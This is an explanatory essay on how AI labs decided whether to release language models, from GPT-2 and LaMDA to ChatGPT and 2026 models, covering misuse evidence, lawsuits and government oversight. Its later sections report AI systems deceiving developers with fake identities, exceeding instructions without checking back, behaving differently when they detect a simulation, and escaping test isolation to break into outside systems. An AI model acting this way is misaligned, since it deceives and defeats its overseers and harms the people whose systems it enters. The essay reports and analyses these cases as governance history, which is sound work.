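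OpenAI's experience with the API had made it less afraid of misuse. It credited lessons from GPT-3 and Codex for some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and it used an automatic filter to warn about or block some harmful content. But the team prepared for this launch as it had for earlier ones, and nothing it learned about misuse in November 2022 explains why it hurried. After ChatGPT's release, Google would prevent less harm by keeping Bard private, since a spammer could use ChatGPT instead. A company that cared only about misuse could therefore have made the same decision to release as one that cared only about competition.

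Nobody released something as useful as ChatGPT in 2020 because the technology was not ready. Technical work also explains part of the ten-month gap between InstructGPT becoming the standard model on the API and ChatGPT's release, because OpenAI needed time to collect conversations and test the result. But for most of that time OpenAI was working towards GPT-4, and by Turley's account it did not decide to build a consumer product until about August. The rest of the delay seems to have come less from caution than from a failure to see that the existing model was already good enough.

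The business explanation fails for OpenAI because ChatGPT was free, carried no advertising and was supposed to be temporary. Altman wrote that an average conversation cost "single-digit cents". If 100,000 people had each had one conversation a day, as in the most optimistic bet, ChatGPT would have cost OpenAI between $1,000 and $9,000 a day. At five million conversations a day, roughly the number of daily visits two months after the release, it would have cost between $50,000 and $450,000. By then OpenAI had a reason to charge, and it announced a $20 monthly subscription.

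Fear of a rival probably determined when OpenAI launched, but this does not show that OpenAI had been holding back to prevent a race. Nobody in these accounts says it had, and the company had been planning to release a stronger model a few months later, which a lab trying not to alarm its competitors would be unlikely to do. Of the three companies, only Anthropic says it held back earlier for this reason.

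The explanations based on reputation, business and competition all predict that Google would follow once a rival succeeded. The dates slightly favor the business explanation. In mid-December, after ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders were still defending their caution. They announced a chatbot after Microsoft had agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the day before Microsoft presented its plans for search. But by then ChatGPT had also grown more popular despite two months of public mistakes, so Google had reason to think that people would forgive a chatbot's errors.

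## Whether the feared harms followed release

By the spring of 2023, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google had all let outsiders talk to chatbots with known faults. The fears that had kept earlier models private can now be checked against those companies' experience and the ways spammers, fraudsters and ordinary users have used language models since.

### Chatbots that embarrassed their makers

Microsoft had the earliest bad experience. In March 2016, before the transformer existed, it put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day users had it posting racist messages and praise for Hitler. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised. People still remembered it in November 2022, when an article in The Conversation compared the new model Galactica with "Microsoft's infamous racist chatbot". Microsoft nevertheless invested in OpenAI in 2019 and added a chatbot to its search engine in 2023.

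Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to American adults on 5 August 2022. Three days later, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that it had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. In Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public demos as necessary for building better chatbots. A quarter of the participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, and had flagged about 290 (0.11%) as inappropriate. People who provoked the chatbot on purpose had little reason to flag the result, so the true share was probably higher. Even at 0.11%, a chatbot that sent one reply to each of Google Assistant's 500 million monthly users would have sent 550,000 inappropriate replies.

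Meta left the demo online. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a paper by Meta's chatbot researchers, reports that users who agreed to share their data supplied more than 353,000 conversations, which Meta released for others to study.

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft began letting selected users try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the chatbot declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and insisted that he and his wife did not love each other. In another conversation, the chatbot wrote that it could get around people's security and privacy without their noticing.

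After a week of testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users had given the answers a thumbs-up. It also acknowledged that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, which tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions, and soon raised the limit to six. A month after the launch, Thurrott's *Microsoft Says Bing Has Now Crossed 100 Million Daily Active Users* reported that a Microsoft executive gave the new version some of the credit for reaching that number, but admitted that Bing's market share was still in the low single digits. The strange conversations had done Bing no visible harm, but the chatbot had not won over many of Google's users.

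Google's mistake was more expensive, at least in market value. According to South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*, the company published an advertisement in which Bard wrongly suggested that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February, two days after announcing the chatbot. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, linked the fall to both the error and a disappointing company event, which fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. To that extent, investors were punishing Google for a lag that its own caution had helped cause.

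A one-day drop in a share price reflects investors' fears but is poor evidence of lasting damage. Google opened Bard to the public the following month. In April, Fortune reported, Pichai told *60 Minutes* that Bard's invented answers were "expected" and that nobody in the field had solved the problem. Four months earlier, Google's leaders had cited the same kind of error to staff as a reason to wait.

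Google was right that a public chatbot would quickly embarrass its maker. Its leaders seem to have overestimated how long the embarrassment would matter, but the evidence comes from only a few large companies, and a smaller one might have found a $100 billion drop in market value harder to survive.

### Why Galactica lasted three days and ChatGPT survived

Galactica and ChatGPT both made up convincing falsehoods. Meta had trained Galactica on data that included 48 million scientific papers, but some of its output was unscientific or highly offensive, and Meta closed the demo on 17 November 2022. A year later Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica had invented things less often than other models because of its scientific training. She gave no figures, but if she was right, accuracy cannot explain why people forgave ChatGPT and not Galactica.

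Pineau's explanation was that people expected a finished product. Meta had promoted Galactica as able to summarise academic literature, write scientific code and produce encyclopedia articles, so people judged it as a tool for writing papers, a use she said Meta had never intended. Inventing facts is one of the worst faults such a tool can have. ChatGPT's users could ask for poems, letters or code, so someone who noticed an error about history could still find it useful for something else. Warnings probably made little difference, since the Galactica demo carried four about invented facts and OpenAI published similar ones.

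Meta had also prepared Galactica less thoroughly than OpenAI had prepared ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback and had run models for customers for two years. Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2023) that his team of eight was overstretched and had released a demo of "a base model without checks". The demo was partly meant to find out what scientists would ask, so that Meta could train later versions to answer. Journalists asked about other subjects instead, which Taylor called a "free goal" for them.

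Meta could have kept the Galactica demo open, as it had kept BlenderBot 3 open through similar criticism in August. Pineau said Meta closed it so that people would not be misled into using it. ChatGPT differed from Galactica in purpose, training and owner, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. ChatGPT also had time to win satisfied users, unlike Galactica, whose demo closed after three days.

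The episode affected Meta's next release more than its business. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama model only to researchers who filled in a form. When someone asked why, LeCun replied that after Galactica people "threw vitriol at our face". A week later someone posted a link to Llama's weights on the forum 4chan. In July Meta released a new version for commercial use.

### Spam, fraud and propaganda

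GPT-3 let OpenAI compare its 2019 predictions of misuse, which ranged from fake news to spam, with what customers did. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model. OpenAI had mainly prepared for political propaganda, but these users wanted the model for many other purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

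OpenAI also expected propagandists to want long articles, so it limited how much text GPT-3 could write at once. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk, much as Eric Zelikman had argued in 2019.

The figure "hundreds" is hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not say how many customers it had checked or how many offenders fell into each group. OpenAI also had an interest in showing its controls worked. Still, OpenAI's post is good evidence that people began misusing GPT-3 within two years, and that a lab running a model on its own servers can catch some of the people who misuse it.

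Researchers from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. Columbia Engineering reports that in April 2025, AI generated 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

No detector can reliably tell whether a machine wrote a particular email, as OpenAI had found with GPT-2, but estimating the machine-written share of a large collection is easier. People wrote almost all spam before ChatGPT, so the researchers could run three detectors on old emails to see how often each raised a false alarm. All three showed a steady rise in machine-written email after ChatGPT's release. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda recognised as malicious, so any emails that AI helped get past the filter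 would be missing from it.

OpenAI's prediction about spam came true about six years later, on a very large scale. The amount of harm is less certain because the study counted messages, not victims. Its lead author said that attackers mostly used AI to fix typos and grammatical errors and had not changed their strategies. Better wording may fool more people, but spam would not necessarily become more profitable even if AI wrote half of it.

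The FBI's fraud records come closer to measuring harm. In 2025, the first year its Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints that mentioned AI, it received 22,364 of them, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses. The true figures are probably higher, because victims who didn't realise AI was involved could not mention it.

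However, the count also includes cloned voices and faked videos, which language models do not produce. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that $632 million of the losses came from investment fraud, where criminals often use faked endorsements by celebrities or executives. Business email compromise accounted for $30 million and romance scams for $19 million. Text from language models may well play a part in all three, but the FBI's figures do not count it separately, and they cover only one year, so they cannot show a trend.

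Researchers had studied propaganda more than any other misuse. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), from the Middlebury group that had tested GPT-2, warned that without safeguards, extremists could probably weaponise such a model with little experimentation. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) at CSET judged that GPT-3 might greatly reduce the work of writing disinformation and help it reach more people.

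Cost would not have stopped a serious propagandist. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier, estimated that someone with a model like GPT-3 could produce as much text as 1% of a year's tweets for about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in labour.

The effect of propaganda is much harder to measure than its amount. A filter can collect spam and count it, but a false post does political harm only if it changes what people believe or do. So even a figure for propaganda like the 51% for spam would not settle whether the early warnings were right. In 2024, Jack Clark judged that the predicted misuses had mattered less than he expected. His impression is well informed, but it is weaker evidence than the email study.

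### The lawsuits against Character.AI

The most serious accusation against a chatbot company in this history is that Character.AI, the startup of De Freitas and Shazeer, contributed to suicides, a harm that OpenAI did not list in 2019. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had sexualised conversations with one of its chatbots, based on *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other families also sued over suicides or psychological harm. Their claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability, according to Fortune (2026).

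The lawsuits ended without a verdict. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The suits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The filings did not disclose the terms and contained no admission of liability. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

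So no court decided whether a chatbot had contributed to a death. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the publicity of a trial. Five lawsuits also cannot show how common such harm is among users.

The families' complaint concerned what intimate conversations might do to a vulnerable young person. It had little to do with false information, the risk Shazeer had in mind when he thought a chatbot friend would be easier to launch because it was free to make things up. Google had tested LaMDA's safety reply by reply and Meena in short conversations, so neither test was designed to detect such an effect. Microsoft also found with Bing that long conversations can go wrong in ways that short ones do not. These cases make Google's refusal to release the chatbot look wiser, though there is no evidence that its executives foresaw this particular danger.

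### Whether keeping GPT-3's weights private bought time

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but never released the weights. GPT-J, which anyone could download from mid-2021, had only about one-thirtieth as many parameters. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, followed in May 2022, though researchers had to ask Meta for access. BLOOM, a model of similar size, came out in July. Rethink Priorities puts the time from GPT-3 to an equally good model with available weights at 23 months, whereas the public waited only about six months for a full-sized copy of GPT-2.

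Cost explains most of the difference. Two students had replicated GPT-2 with about $50,000 of computing. GPT-3 was far more expensive, and EleutherAI failed to replicate it. By 2022, better chips and free software for training large models had made replication cheaper, as Cottier's estimates show.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
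| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The estimates are rough. Cottier thought the total for GPT-3 could be between $15 million and $130 million. But the estimates suggest that withholding weights gains more time when a model is expensive to copy, which GPT-2 was not.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 from people who could not afford to build a similar model, but it hardly delayed rich competitors. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model, by December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier argues that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and computing power, and mainly lacked the insight that such models were so useful. OpenAI's paper gave them that insight. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models. He estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and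 on the benefits of scale, another lab would have needed about six months to make the same discovery.

Delaying a paper can slow rivals. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He believes this slowed the spread of such models significantly, but did not calculate by how much. Sharing weights only with approved people gains much less time. Llama's weights leaked after a week, and Solaiman reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first let people use it online.

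Some people used the time to prepare. The Middlebury researchers studied GPT-3 in 2020 through OpenAI's academic access programme, and urged governments and the AI industry to start work on policy, social norms and public education as soon as possible. In October 2021 OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory held a workshop for 30 experts, described in beSpacific's *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*. The organisers' report drew on more than a year of research and came out in January 2023, after ChatGPT's public release.

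This outside work consisted of forecasts and recommendations. The most practical preparation took place at OpenAI, which built filters for hate speech, self-harm and other banned content and learned to track misuse. Much of that progress came from having customers, because OpenAI designed its first defences around the wrong threats and corrected them after seeing real cases. The API made the delay before wide release more useful than complete secrecy would have, since OpenAI could learn from a limited number of users before it had millions.

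### What withholding cost

Of the effects of withholding models, the benefits people missed are the hardest to estimate. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 had given some customers "massive productivity improvements" in copywriting and summarising, and had let others analyse large amounts of written feedback, which had not been feasible before. It added that these uses sometimes eliminated jobs and sometimes created new ones, and that it did not have a good understanding of the net effect. If OpenAI could not estimate the benefits of a model that people were using, any figure for what the public lost by not having Meena would be a guess.

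The harm that closed models did to research is clearer. Solaiman warns that the developer of a fully closed model may publish only flattering examples. DeepMind openly reported many of Gopher's faults in its paper, but outsiders could not repeat its tests or try ones that DeepMind had not thought of. This matters because OpenAI found that existing academic tests often failed to reflect the risks it saw among real users. Solaiman also argues that when fewer kinds of people help to develop a system, it is more likely to work badly for some groups. Meta's open demo of BlenderBot 3 gave researchers more than 155,000 pieces of feedback from ordinary adults, though all were in the United States.

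Solaiman's broadest objection is that closed models concentrate power. A few large companies, mostly in Western countries, decide how systems behave for users worldwide, while the people most affected have little say. Cottier's findings suggest that secrecy was only part of the cause of this concentration. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 in the two years after GPT-3's publication came from a company with more than $10 million, or from such a company working with a university or a state body. Publishing GPT-3's weights would not have given anyone else the money to train its successor.

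Releasing the model would have let more people run and examine it. After the release of OPT-175B and BLOOM, Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run such a model on their own equipment, without another company's API. He expected the leading labs to publish less and thought this would be good on the whole, because he was worried about how many developers would compete to build much more powerful systems. He wanted fewer competitors, which Solaiman considers a drawback of restricting release.

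## How labs decide what to release

Six decisions shaped most of this history. The table shows who made each one and why, what evidence they had, and what happened later.

| Decision | Who decided | Stated reason | Evidence consulted | Competitive position | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: withhold the larger versions, February 2019 | OpenAI's staff | Misuse | A few demonstrations, then nine months of surveys, detection tests and forum monitoring | Ahead, but others could copy the model | Reversed in November 2019, after OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
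| Meena: no public demo, January 2020 | Google's executives | Safety and bias | Ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were | Best chatbot on its own test, no popular rival | Never released |
| GPT-3: sell access but keep the weights, June 2020 | OpenAI's managers | Income, high running costs, control over misuse | Reviews of customers' apps during a private test | Ahead, but in need of money | Waiting list dropped in November 2021, weights still private |
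| LaMDA: no open public access, 2021–22 | Google's executives | Standards for safety and fairness | Ethics reviews, raters' scores for safety and accuracy | Among the leaders, with search advertising to protect | Reversed in February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT |
| Claude: keep for research, 2022 | Anthropic's leaders | Not speeding up progress in AI capabilities (stated in March 2023) | Internal safety tests | A new company with a few rivals | Reversed by March 2023, after ChatGPT |
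| ChatGPT: release to everyone, November 2022 | OpenAI's executives, without telling the board | Learning from users' feedback | Experience with the API, tests by staff and some outsiders | Worried that a rival would go first | Confirmed: OpenAI planned a temporary preview but kept it online |

In all six cases, employees of the company that owned the model decided whether to release it. None of the companies announced in advance what evidence would change its decision. Most of the restrictions were temporary, and only Meena and GPT-3's weights stayed private.

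Six cases are too few to establish general rules, and these six are not independent. LaMDA was a later version of Meena, and some of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3. The release of ChatGPT, one of the six decisions, changed two of the others. Even if the cases were independent, a rule that held only 61% of the time would fit all six about one time in twenty. The table also leaves out any model that a lab built and never mentioned.

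### Whether a few managers decide alone

No outside body had to approve ChatGPT, which was normal. In 2023 Solaiman wrote that the field had no standards body for releases and that developers largely made the decisions themselves. She thought that developers were most likely to understand their own systems, but that a single organisation rarely had all the expertise needed to predict the effects on society.

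Managers also have financial reasons to decide badly. When OpenAI cancelled a model on safety grounds in 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) agreed with the decision but called it "negligent and naive" to leave such choices to any private company. Jackson argued that a company gains by selling the best model on the market, and that a careful company cannot make its competitors act the same way.

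However, the managers had less freedom than the table suggests. Two students limited how long OpenAI could keep a model like GPT-2 from the public. If Musk's lawyers are right, Microsoft's money came with pressure to sell products. De Freitas and Shazeer responded to Google's refusals by leaving and releasing their own chatbot.

It is also unclear whether an outside body would have decided better. In November 2022 it would still have had to choose between Google's fixed standard of safety and OpenAI's comparison with existing products. ChatGPT might have failed Google's test and passed OpenAI's, so the choice of standard would have mattered as much as who applied it. The body's members would also have been biased toward caution, since people would blame them for approving a harmful model but seldom for blocking a useful one.

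### Whether the stated reasons explain the decisions

The reasons labs gave for withholding models were often true, but they did not always fully explain the decision. Google said LaMDA was not safe enough to release, and its measurements supported that claim. But Google announced Bard while the faults remained, so they cannot have been the only reason it held LaMDA back.

In December 2022, Google's leaders cited the company's reputation to their staff as a reason for keeping LaMDA private. Google could fairly argue that it changed its policy in 2023 because keeping LaMDA private protected people less once anyone could use ChatGPT, but that would not explain the earlier concern about reputation.

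The reasons a lab left out of its public explanation are more informative than whether its stated reason was sufficient, because large companies rarely do anything for a single reason. The labs differed in how much they left out. OpenAI left out little when it opened the GPT-3 API, since it put income first on its list of reasons. Google spoke publicly about harm to other people and discussed its reputation mainly in private. Anthropic said nothing about withholding Claude until it was launching the product.

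### Whether rivals matter more than safety evidence

Google kept LaMDA restricted for a year after making it safer, then announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT's release, apparently because executives were worried about competitors. Both companies seem to have changed their plans faster in response to a rival's product, or the rumour of one, than in response to any test result.

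OpenAI later wrote this possibility into its rules. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, said that the company might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause can be defended on the same grounds as Google's change of policy, but it also lets the least careful lab lower the standard for others.

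The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

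OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model anyway. News of the cancellation came a day before its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, as they had with GPT-2. He doubted it was one, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

The Astra case shows that a bad test result can stop a release within weeks, even when competition is intense. But each month of waiting hurt OpenAI less than it had hurt Google in 2022. OpenAI was already selling an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement, not its whole place in the market. It also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready by November. Google had no public chatbot when ChatGPT appeared.

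The evidence also differed in kind, since Astra's results were unfavorable and the model was about to go on sale, while LaMDA's were favorable and the model had no launch date. Labs may react faster to evidence against a planned release than to evidence for an unplanned one, though two models are hardly enough to show it. If they do, the comparison between rivals and safety evidence is too simple.

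OpenAI also applied its caution unevenly. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. In simulations, it had made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

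### Rules proposed between 2019 and 2022

People had tried to replace case-by-case judgment with common rules since GPT-2. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and research groups, began developing norms for publishing risky research. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the Partnership was considering staged release and internal reviews in 2019, and some members were already trying out its ideas. Salesforce used those ideas when it decided to publish its language model CTRL. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon took advice from a Partnership committee when they designed a contest for detecting faked videos.

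The Partnership published its recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work, lab managers to consider these harms earlier, and conferences to review risky papers separately. These were sensible rules for academic publishing, but OpenAI had already published its GPT-3 paper and kept the weights private. The harder question was who could use the model, which conferences could not decide because OpenAI controlled access through its API.

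In 2022, Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed what he called structured access, in which a developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it under controlled conditions. The controls have to limit what people can do with the model and stop them from getting round those limits by altering or copying it. A developer can do both through an API, but not by publishing the weights, because people can then alter or copy the model.

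Structured access describes fairly well what OpenAI did with GPT-3. The weakness of this approach is that the developer still decides who gets access and what they may study, which was the main complaint about GPT-2.

In May 2022, four Stanford researchers proposed that an outside board review requests for access to large models. A researcher would tell the board what kind of access the project needed and how it would manage the risks. If the board approved, the developer would provide the access. Such a board could have widened access in stages without the long separate negotiations that OpenAI had with its GPT-2 partners, but only if developers agreed to take part.

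In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere of Canada and AI21 Labs of Israel, which all sold access to language models, published a set of shared practices. They recommended that developers prohibit misuse and enforce the ban, reduce unintended harm, document known weaknesses, and work with people outside the company, including by publishing what they learned about safety.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than six months later and, because it had added filters and published warnings, could say it had followed much of this advice. The practices covered how to run a language model responsibly once customers had it. They set no level of safety that a model had to reach before release, so they could not be used to decide whether OpenAI should wait or whether Google had waited long enough.

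### Company procedures in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, defines levels of dangerous capability. When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

For each such model, staff prepare one report on what it can do and another on its safeguards. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This is a large change from November 2022, when the board learned about ChatGPT from social media. But the rules mainly determine what evidence managers must consider, and the same few people still decide whether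 a risk is small enough.

A model can be released even at the highest level. OpenAI rated Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person directing each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and released it. Later that month, the company rejected GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved.

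Rules also need people to apply them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November 2026 divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees can use the model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring software can detect unsafe actions. Before a public release, the company runs more tests and examines the alerts that came up while employees were using the model.

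This procedure would have given OpenAI better evidence about ChatGPT than the "limited evaluations" of 2022. OpenAI admits that its stronger requirements slow releases. It still writes the tests and judges the results, though it has begun to let outsiders inspect more of its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

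Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors can still find faults that OpenAI missed, as the GPT-2 partners could in 2019, but neither group gained a veto over release.

### Anthropic's Glasswing programme

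In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. It instead offered a strict form of structured access through Project Glasswing, a programme intended to give defenders a head start over attackers. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

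Launch partners use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic has promised to share what it learns with the rest of the industry. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June. That brought the total to around 200, in more than 15 countries.

The programme addresses one of the main objections to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, that withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. It gives software makers a head start on repairing the flaws that Mythos finds. The partners include Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft, so keeping the model's abilities from rivals was evidently not the main purpose. But Anthropic chose who got the head start, and a small company or a hospital outside the programme had to rely on others to fix its software.

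Anthropic described the limits as temporary. It said such models needed stronger safeguards against cyberattacks before general release, and in late May it expected to have them within weeks, according to 9to5Mac (2026). However, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that it also restricted two later versions, Mythos 5 and 5.1, to small groups of vetted organisations.

### The US government's part

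From 2017 to 2022 no government approved or blocked any of the releases in the table. The US government began approving and blocking model releases in 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models the framework covers, using a classified test.

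A developer that joins can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before offering it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials can choose together. Public release may therefore come well after the 30 days. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created one without existing legal authority or a new law from Congress.

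Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the company restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to some US organisations, with the government's approval.

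Altman said OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June the company released it to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

Liberal and libertarian critics both objected to how officials handled these events. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the liberal Center for American Progress accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one administration can decide in secret who gets a model and when, which could let it favor its allies. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that officials justified the export controls with verbal evidence and that nobody reported an expert-led evaluation. Anthropic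 said it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so his two pieces are not independent evidence.

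Lab managers no longer decide entirely alone what to release, but the decisions are not much more predictable. Google had published the AI Principles it cited when it refused to release LaMDA, whereas a developer in the summer of 2026 could not read the government's rules in full. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the policy as a series of interventions in individual companies.

### Models that work before release

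When OpenAI delayed GPT-2's release, a model the public could not use had little effect outside the lab. By 2022 there were some exceptions. Google used technology from the LaMDA project in search, and OpenAI's staff were using GPT-4 every day months before anyone outside could. Labs now give unreleased models much of their own programming and research to do, and OpenAI treats use by employees as a regular stage before release, during which a model can have access to the internet and the company's systems.

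A model can cause harm before a lab releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models and had turned down some safeguards to see the full risk. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes.

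A lab also gives up less by waiting if it can use the model internally. Google earned nothing from Meena by keeping it private, and Anthropic lost potential customers while it held back Claude. A lab that uses an unreleased model to write software and run experiments still gets some value from it, and may build the next model sooner. Holding back a product to avoid a race would then achieve less than Anthropic hoped in 2022, because labs could keep racing with models the public had never seen.

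Rules that apply only at release miss these effects. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. Laws have started to cover internal use, but only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to laws in California and the European Union, applies to the company's released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might evade human oversight.
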